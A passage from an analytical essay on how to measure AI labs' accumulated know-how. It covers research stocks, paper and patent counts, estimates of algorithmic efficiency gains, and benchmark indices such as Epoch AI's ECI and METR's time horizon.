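The idea production function already contains a stock of this kind. With λ = 1 it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,R\,A^{1-\beta}$$

Multiply both sides by βA^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of A^β, and A disappears from the right:

$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta\theta R$$

Each unit of effort now adds the same amount to A^β, however much the lab already knows. If C is all the effort since some starting date, when algorithmic efficiency was A₀, then

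$$A^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta\theta\,C$$

Once the lab has done far more research than it had at the start, the first term on the right hardly matters, and A grows roughly in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. Since λ = 1, this exponent equals r, the returns to research. With β = 0.5, for example, each doubling of cumulative effort roughly quadruples A.

So A^β is a perpetual inventory of research effort with no depreciation. Griliches pointed out that a plain weighted sum of past research implies no diminishing returns within a year, which means λ = 1 in the notation here. If λ is smaller, one should add up R^λ instead.

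This changes how much a lab's history counts. If one lab has tripled its effort every year for a decade, and a newcomer matches its effort this year after doing nothing before, the newcomer has two thirds of the older lab's stock at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the newcomer has 42 percent, because the older lab's yearly additions grow only 1.73-fold and the latest year makes up a smaller part of its total. The lower figure fits better with Dierickx and Cool's view that crash programmes produce less know-how per dollar. Neither figure includes the public knowledge that the newcomer gets for free.

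If a lab also forgets a fixed percentage of A each year, the same steps turn A^β into a stock that depreciates at about β times that rate. As long as effort grows steadily, forgetting doesn't affect r, so a forecaster can ignore it.

That stops being true when effort levels off. In the earlier example with λ = β = 1, effort tripled every year and then stayed flat for three years, during which A rose 4.3-fold. If the lab also loses 20 percent of A every year, the rise is 3.4-fold, and with a 40 percent loss it is 2.7-fold. Forecasters would therefore need to know δ once effort levels off, but nobody could estimate it before then, and the leading labs haven't reached that point yet.

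### Stocks of research equipment

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, use the perpetual inventory formula to add up American research investment, with 15 percent depreciation, into a stock of R&D capital. By R&D capital they mean the equipment that researchers work with, from computers to telescopes. This stock and research labour are inputs to their production function, and the output is new patent applications. In the approach described above, the stock instead represents the knowledge itself.

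For an AI lab, the counterpart of Growiec and colleagues' R&D capital is its chips. Know-how is a separate stock, since a lab that sold or lost its chips would still know how to train a good model. The two are easy to confuse because both stocks are calculated with the same formula and because spending data mix them. The investment series that Growiec and colleagues use seems to include researchers' pay as well as equipment, in which case their "capital" is partly accumulated knowledge.

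They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between equipment and researchers, which means the two are complements. They infer that ideas haven't become harder to find, and that researchers instead lack the increasingly sophisticated equipment they need to find them. This inference is less secure if the equipment stock is partly a knowledge stock.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, build a similar stock for computing. They divide each year's American investment in computers by the price of computing power, then add up the results, allowing for depreciation of older machines. They combine this stock with the number of computer scientists, giving computing an elasticity of 0.2 and labour 0.8. They base these weights on the share of value added paid to workers in the research services industry rather than fitting them to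 the data on AI.

The measures of output include the numbers of AI papers and AI patents published each year, both of which have doubled about every ten years. Computing power has doubled about every two years. With an elasticity of 0.2, output would double every ten years if computing power doubled every two, so the model seems to explain the difference in growth rates.

But that calculation accounts for all the growth in papers without counting any growth in staff. If the number of computer scientists had doubled every twenty years, the model would predict that output doubled about every seven years. Douglas and Verstyuk report that papers and patents mostly exceed the model's predictions in the early decades and fall short in the last one, as they would if the model predicted growth that was too fast.

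Their computing stock also covers the whole economy, and they assume that AI research always used the same fraction of it. They doubt this assumption, noting that Nvidia's revenue grew from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

### Counting papers, citations and patents

Papers and patents have one clear advantage over spending, because a failed project usually produces few of them. In 2023 Epoch AI compared industry labs by their publications, citations, training run sizes and algorithmic innovations. This made sense for the years when leading labs still published many of their main methods.

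Counts can also help measure a research team's skill. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) trained a neural network to infer the skill of the teams behind 151 computer vision models from the team members' publication records. Its estimates explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the publication outcomes studied, compared with less than 20 percent for standard linear models. The test is somewhat circular, since it uses publications to predict publications. The method also can't work for someone who joined a lab in 2023 and has published nothing since.

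Secrecy can make a lab's stock of papers shrink while its know-how grows. Suppose a lab has published 300 papers a year for so long that, with 20 percent annual depreciation, its stock has settled at 1,500. The lab then decides that its best work is too valuable to share, triples its research effort each year and publishes only 50 papers a year. After two years its stock has fallen 30 percent, to 1,050, although the lab probably learned more in those two years than ever before.

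Citations are also a flawed measure of one lab's know-how because they show that other people have read about a method and perhaps use it, so rivals already have the heavily cited methods. Mertens and colleagues suspect that private advantages come from things like good datasets and engineering excellence, which papers seldom describe in enough detail for anyone to cite.

Papers are less misleading as a measure for the whole field, but counting them is a poor way to measure progress. If algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles about every nine months and papers double every ten years, A doubles about thirteen times for each doubling of papers. Because papers grow slowly, depreciation again matters to the size of their stock. If papers double every ten years, the stock is 15 times the latest year's output with no depreciation and 4 times with 20 percent annual depreciation.

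Adding patents into a stock requires deciding how much each one is worth. *Research Productivity and Patent Quality* (2002) built a quality index from four characteristics of each patent and applied it to American manufacturers between 1980 and 1993. Firms with more patents per unit of research spending tended to have lower-quality patents, so a raw count would have overstated the differences in what these firms got from their research.

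The choice of patent measure can also determine whether output per researcher appears to rise or fall. In the data that Growiec and colleagues use for 1968 to 2019, new patent applications per researcher grew by about 1.1 percent a year. Dividing applications by the number of patents in force gives the growth rate of the stock, and that rate per researcher fell by about 1.3 percent a year. Both calculations assume that a patent from 2019 represents as much new knowledge as one from 1968. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have become more willing to patent and that the average quality of patents may have declined.

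A drift in quality like this can distort the estimated returns to research. Samaniego's *R&D and Growth* (2007) shows that estimates of the knowledge production function from patent data may be biased. An invented case shows how large the bias from quality drift could be. A field has a fixed number of researchers who produce the same amount of real knowledge every year, regardless of how much is already known. In the idea production function this means β = 1, and with λ = 1 the returns to research are also 1.

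Now suppose that firms split their inventions into more and more patents, so that the number of patents per unit of knowledge grows by 5 percent a year. The number of new patents grows at the same rate, and soon the stock of patents does too. An economist who counts patents sees a constant staff whose output rises in proportion to the existing stock. The economist concludes that β = 0, as in Romer's original model, and that doubling both the staff and the stock would quadruple the yearly output of ideas. The estimated returns to research are then infinite, although their true value is 1.

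## Algorithmic efficiency as a measure of what labs know

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is a measure of know-how based on the models labs produce, rather than on their spending, papers or patents. When a lab matches an old score with less training compute than anyone needed before, somebody has presumably learned something, whether or not they published it.

Forecasters calculate algorithmic efficiency, A, much as economists calculate technological progress. Economists estimate how much of a country's growth in output comes from having more machines and workers, and attribute the rest, called the Solow residual, to technology. Cunningham and colleagues write the AI version as C = A × T, where T is training compute and C is an index of capability, scaled so that it would rise in proportion to T if methods never changed. A is therefore C divided by T. Like the Solow residual, it also includes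 measurement errors and the effects of any inputs the forecaster left out.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations, and 18 months later another model gets the same score with 2 × 10^24. The gain is 5-fold over 18 months, or 5^(12/18) = 2.9-fold a year. This estimate depends on accurate compute figures. If the second model really used 4 × 10^24 operations, the yearly gain falls to 1.8-fold. Over six years, the same twofold error would change the yearly rate by only about 12 percent, so estimates over longer periods are more reliable.

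### Estimates of the yearly gain

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate a yearly rate from real models. One is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and release date across many models.

The standard estimate, a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. If labs with better methods also train bigger models, for instance, the fit can't separate the effect of methods from the effect of size. Parker Whitfill has argued that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than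 the paper estimated, and Ho concedes that this objection is potentially devastating. The data also stop in 2023, so the figure is best treated as an estimate of past progress.

The training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Errors in the estimate matter less here because the target is fixed and the period is long. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a technique that saves compute at that size may not save the same proportion in a frontier run.

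The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and draws a separate line for each capability level. The median line gives a 16-fold gain per year. The 60-fold figure is a subjectively weighted average of the lines, and the overall forecast for the following year is a 20-fold gain.

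Ho's own best guess is about 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training (the later phases that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or reasoner). He admits that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Data | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 3-fold (95 percent interval 1.5 to 64) |
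| GPT-2 level, in Cunningham and colleagues | One fixed target, 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 2.5-fold |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold; expects 20-fold (80 percent interval 2 to 200) |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Earlier estimates and case studies | All training | 10-fold (80 percent interval 2 to 50) |

Over three years, a 3-fold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold, and a 60-fold yearly gain compounds to 216,000-fold. The estimates measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense.

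### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. This rate is needed to estimate how soon a small group could copy today's best model. Forecasting next year's best model requires an estimate of progress at the frontier, meaning the gain that better methods will bring to the largest training runs. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how old methods would have performed at a scale where nobody used them.

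Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make catch-up much faster. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho discusses, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, which gives an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold, but training both models took 103 percent of the original compute. Distillation is still useful know-how, especially when many small models share one teacher. But if a lab's largest run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation lets it match that model with much less compute without letting it build a better one with another 10^25.

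Post-training explains some of the remaining difference. Ho and Arden Berg estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute on some benchmarks. If that gain arrived over two years, it would raise a 3-fold yearly rate to about 9.5-fold, close to Ho's overall guess. But the gain may happen only once, and A counts only the saving in training compute, while these models need far more inference compute to answer a question.

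The data are also sparse, since labs have published little about training compute since 2024 and almost nothing about post-training compute. When models are released close together, extrapolating to a yearly rate can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a full year would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold. One of MIRI's capability levels gives 30,000-fold. Outliers like these are a reason to prefer MIRI's median to its weighted average. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks themselves, which would make any of these rates too high.

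The remaining estimate is fairly vague. Ho thinks "several times per year" is a defensible rate of efficiency improvement, because the results of different methods are all consistent with it. That rate seems about right for catch-up progress, but the evidence is weaker for progress at the frontier.

### Adding up the discoveries

A 10-fold gain every year would mean that methods became about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are in design. If researchers made that much progress, one should be able to list their discoveries and add up the efficiency gains.

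Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do this for 2012–2023, the period for which Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team started with ablations, in which they replaced a model's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. The model had only 3.6 million parameters and used the Transformer architecture, as nearly all current language models do.

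The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalization earlier in each layer. Normalization keeps signals inside the network at a steady size. A modern optimizer saved 1.67-fold, and a newer way of representing word order saved 1.44-fold. No other tested change saved as much as 1.2-fold.

These savings also overlap. Multiplying them by each other and by the gain from switching from LSTMs (an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time) to Transformers predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. That car may run worse than a Model T, so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

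The researchers couldn't test everything, so they took some figures from other research: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These bring the total to about 76-fold, which is short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save more compute in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to each:

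$$L - 1.9 = k\,T^{-\alpha}$$

L is the prediction error, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, and k and α depend on the architecture. The measured α is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. To match a Transformer trained with T operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as T^0.39, so each tenfold increase in T multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

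The advantage was 7.9-fold at a high prediction error, which small runs can reach, and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Removing the components that researchers had added to Transformers since 2017 barely changed α, so they save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale.

The other change that matters more at scale is in how labs divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used Chinchilla's formula to calculate how much compute the older advice would waste, rather than running an experiment. They also assumed that labs followed the advice current at the time, but it is unclear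 whether this was true for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues put the compute frontier in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms. In a version for the ICML 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues had accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, with scale-dependent changes again making up close to 90 percent.

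The revised total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare their yearly gain of 2.1-fold with 2.83-fold for the 2024 paper, but a 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years is 2.5-fold a year, so the yearly rates are closer than their comparison suggests.

I would be wrong to put much weight on the exact total.

The experiments took eight older GPUs about three days, and the extrapolation extends their results by roughly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two values of α by 25 percent, while holding fixed the error measured at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTMs may also have been tuned less well, since the field has spent years learning how to train Transformers and little time on scaling LSTMs. The finding that scale-dependent changes dominate is more robust, because it held in all of these sensitivity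 checks.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller study with similar results, which used a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold or more for the Transformer in large runs. However, the team classified methods partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models, which isn't the same as measuring them at several scales.

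### Progress without new discoveries

Because efficiency gains vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year but more and more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. Since the methods never change, the 63 percent annual rise comes entirely from more compute and reflects no new knowledge.

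Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme toy model to show what this does to the residual method:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

The smaller of A and T sets the limit. Better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. With invented numbers, and a lab that already has better methods than its compute can exploit, the model gives these results:

| Case | True A | T | Capability C | Measured A (C/T) |
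|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Ten times the compute, same methods | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times better methods, same compute | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the second row, the forecaster credits researchers with a tenfold gain, although they discovered nothing. In the third row, researchers made a tenfold improvement, but the forecaster records no progress. The usual formula would work if A were below T, but past data on C and T alone can't show which case applies.

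The error matters most when compute and research stop growing together. If AI systems take over research and improve methods a hundredfold while training compute stays fixed, the usual formula predicts a hundredfold rise in capability, but in the toy model capability can't exceed T², however good the methods become. Estimates of the returns to research would also be too high, because some of the gains attributed to research effort came from bigger training runs.

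Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own model. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they had a lot of compute. Researchers short of compute would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Efficiency could then keep rising on fixed compute.

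This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10^16 operations may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of better hardware. Many researchers had small budgets in that decade and good reason to improve small runs. But the study covers well-known methods that large models later used, so it could have missed methods that work only for small ones.

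Josephson reports a different objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers might discover large-scale methods by extrapolating from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs are rare. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which would have been a large amount of compute a few years ago. Both points seem partly right, since a lab needn't run every experiment at full size but does need enough compute to see whether a method's advantage is growing.

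Cunningham and colleagues overstate the case when they say that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong, because the result depends on a long extrapolation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

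### Better algorithms or better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that algorithmic progress has come mostly from better training data. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He says he is arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

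Patel and Han ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because prediction errors on different texts aren't comparable. At the largest scale, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

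Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Their compute savings do overlap, however, so combining the separate savings overstates the total, as it did with the ablations. The savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

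The importance of data may also shrink with scale. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity to spare for bad text. Large models can absorb more of it, and they need so much text that strict filtering would mean training them on the same material many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets were within 3-fold of each other in efficiency. But neither study tests the proprietary data that labs now buy, or the environments in which models practise tasks by trial and error.

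Purchased data is a problem for treating A as a measure of know-how. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from big AI labs. If a lab pays doctors and mathematicians to write examples, its models may reach a given score with less compute. The residual method counts this as higher efficiency, even though the lab may have learned only whom to hire. Choosing the right examples does take know-how, but to separate that know-how from the effect of buying data, forecasters would need to count spending on data as an input.

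The residual method attributes some gains from know-how to compute. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory. A lab that learns to train on ten times as many chips without the run collapsing has gained know-how, but the method records only a tenfold increase in compute.

### How a 600-fold saving breaks down

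Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), divides progress into five kinds. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm. He guesses that these, apart from the Transformer, have improved efficiency by less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The second is methods for handling longer texts, which he doesn't quantify, and the third is data. The fourth is optimization for particular hardware, which can improve efficiency a lot but has a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its capacity. The fifth covers changes such as reasoning and training on human feedback, which give models new abilities rather than reducing the compute needed for old ones.

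This leads him to doubt a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods were yielding gains of about 4-fold a year in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would compound to 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent because of connection problems, and its engineers bring it back to 60. They may call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who also counts the new chips at full value has counted the same gain twice. Commenters replied that Amodei meant only the current rate, and Amodei did cite a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes thinks the implied total is still at least 3,000-fold. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

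As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific optimization and 8-fold from better data.

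Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. On this split, A rose 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold a year implied by the 700-fold fall in training time. If the 2.5-fold figure also includes faster chips, it overstates A's growth. Byrnes's factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to 600, but they fit reasonably well with the 3.7-fold and 12.0-fold gains that Patel and Han later measured for recipes and data. A direct check would take little computing, since nanochat trains in three hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips.

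## Benchmark scores as a measure of what labs know

To calculate algorithmic efficiency (A), a forecaster has to decide when two models are equally capable. Forecasters usually judge this by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that labs and outside testers run on many models. They also use the scores directly to track each lab's progress.

A percentage score on one benchmark can track a lab's progress only for a short time. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of the AIME, a hard competition for American secondary-school students. Later models could barely improve on the GSM8K score, and the mock AIME was too hard to distinguish GPT-4 from much weaker models. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near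 the top. The usable range can also be narrower than 0 to 100 percent, because guessing earns 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100 percent.

Anyone tracking a lab from 2023 to 2026 therefore has to change tests along the way and know how scores on the old and new tests compare.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

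The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It borrows from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. C_m becomes the model's ECI. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

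Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below come from Epoch AI, and the other two follow from the formula.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 percent | 25 percent |
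| 150 | 59 percent | 72 percent |
| 160 | 76 percent | 95 percent |
| 170 | 88 percent | 99 percent |

If a lab's models gained ten ECI points every year, their ARC-AGI score would rise by 47 percentage points in the first year, 23 in the second and 4 in the third. Someone who looked only at its ARC-AGI scores would conclude that the lab had nearly stopped improving.

The fit estimates models' capabilities from their scores. Suppose a model gets 59 percent on WeirdML, which suggests an ECI of 150, and 48 percent on ARC-AGI, which suggests 145. A steeper benchmark gives a more precise estimate of capability, as long as the model's score isn't near the benchmark's floor or ceiling. ARC-AGI is the steeper of the two, so if both are equally noisy, it counts almost seven times as much as WeirdML, and the best estimate is about 145.6.

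Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of models tested on more than one. In its data on three maths benchmarks, Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common. Meta's Llama 2-7B has a score only on GSM8K (17 percent), while GPT-5 has scores only on the mock AIME (87 percent) and the harder FrontierMath (25 percent). But GPT-4o mini scored 91 percent on GSM8K and 7 percent on the mock AIME. Epoch AI uses results like these to estimate how much harder the mock AIME is than GSM8K, which lets it place Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 on the same scale.

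The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used a different scale, on which GPT-4 had 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 20 ECI points, so GPT-4, which is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, converts to 125. Epoch AI's later fit on different data put it at 125.7.

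### The Bayesian revision

The original paper estimated the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. Its error bars show how far one model's capability could move before the fit got 5 percent worse. They give a rough idea of precision, but not the probability that the true value lies within them.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for calculating the ECI, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of one. An AI model's ECI is now its average across these sets, and its 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison of AI models as the reasons for the change. Counting the sets in which one AI model scores higher than another can show that it is ahead in, say, 95 percent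 of them, even when their intervals overlap.

The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that scores vary less near 0 and 100 percent. If a benchmark's scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50 percent, they scatter by 6 points around an expected 90 percent. A model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI. Previously, any four scores were enough, including some that carried almost no information.

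The scores of the two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction. The interval for every other model describes its position relative to those anchors. A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data, even if nobody has retested the model.

The Bayesian model can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The formula makes this plausible. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9 percent puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent puts it only 22 points above. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but a test with 50 questions can't distinguish 99 from 99.9 percent. The problem matters most for the strongest models, because they get perfect scores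 most often.

### METR's time horizon

The other common measure of output comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can take over two hours of someone's work.

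Time horizons, measured in hours, are easier to interpret than ECI points, and the two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. According to Epoch AI, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points when the index was launched.

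But the time horizon also has a ceiling. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and very long tasks are expensive to write and time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At 5 points per doubling, a model would reach that limit at an ECI of about 162. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the old relationship still held, its horizon would be over 80 hours, which is too long to measure reliably with METR's current tasks.

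### A lab's score and its know-how

Both measures mix know-how with compute. A lab can raise its score by running an old training recipe on more chips, so a forecaster who wants to know what the lab has learned must first subtract the effect of compute. Doing so raises the same difficulties as it does in measuring algorithmic efficiency.

A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer the questions, even when the lab's know-how is the same. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 138.1 when it answers directly and 142.5 when it can first reason for up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 4.4-point difference equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier. On the mock AIME, the model's score rises from 36 to 78 percent with reasoning.

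Outsiders can usually test only the models a lab lets them use, so the lab's measured capability stays flat between releases and then jumps. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 174. Anthropic presumably learned most of what went into the newer model well before its release. Some of the eight points could also come from the Bayesian revision, which Epoch AI published between the two reports.

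Labs can also train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates how far they trail the closed labs. Labs may also report only their favourable results, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards. This helps against selective reporting but doesn't correct for models trained to do well on the benchmarks.

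### Rankings that change with the test

A single score can also hide differences in what labs are good at. Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones and found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They call this weak evidence that the two labs optimise for different skills.

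The same problem affects comparisons of newer models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark but found it weak at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Its creators chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. A different model could well have ranked first on a benchmark with more software tasks.

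A small change in how subjects are weighted can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, lab A scores 170 in mathematics and 160 in software, while lab B scores 163 and 169. With equal weights, B leads by 166 to 165. If mathematics gets 60 percent of the weight, A leads by 166 to 165.4. The ECI has no explicit subject weights, but adding several mathematics benchmarks to its collection would have a similar effect.

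Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths score of 160 does as well on maths tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, even if its own general ECI is 155.

Other researchers have replaced the single capability with four. They wanted to put people on the same scale as models, but most people do very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can produce both orderings. In the four-skill version, the expected score is

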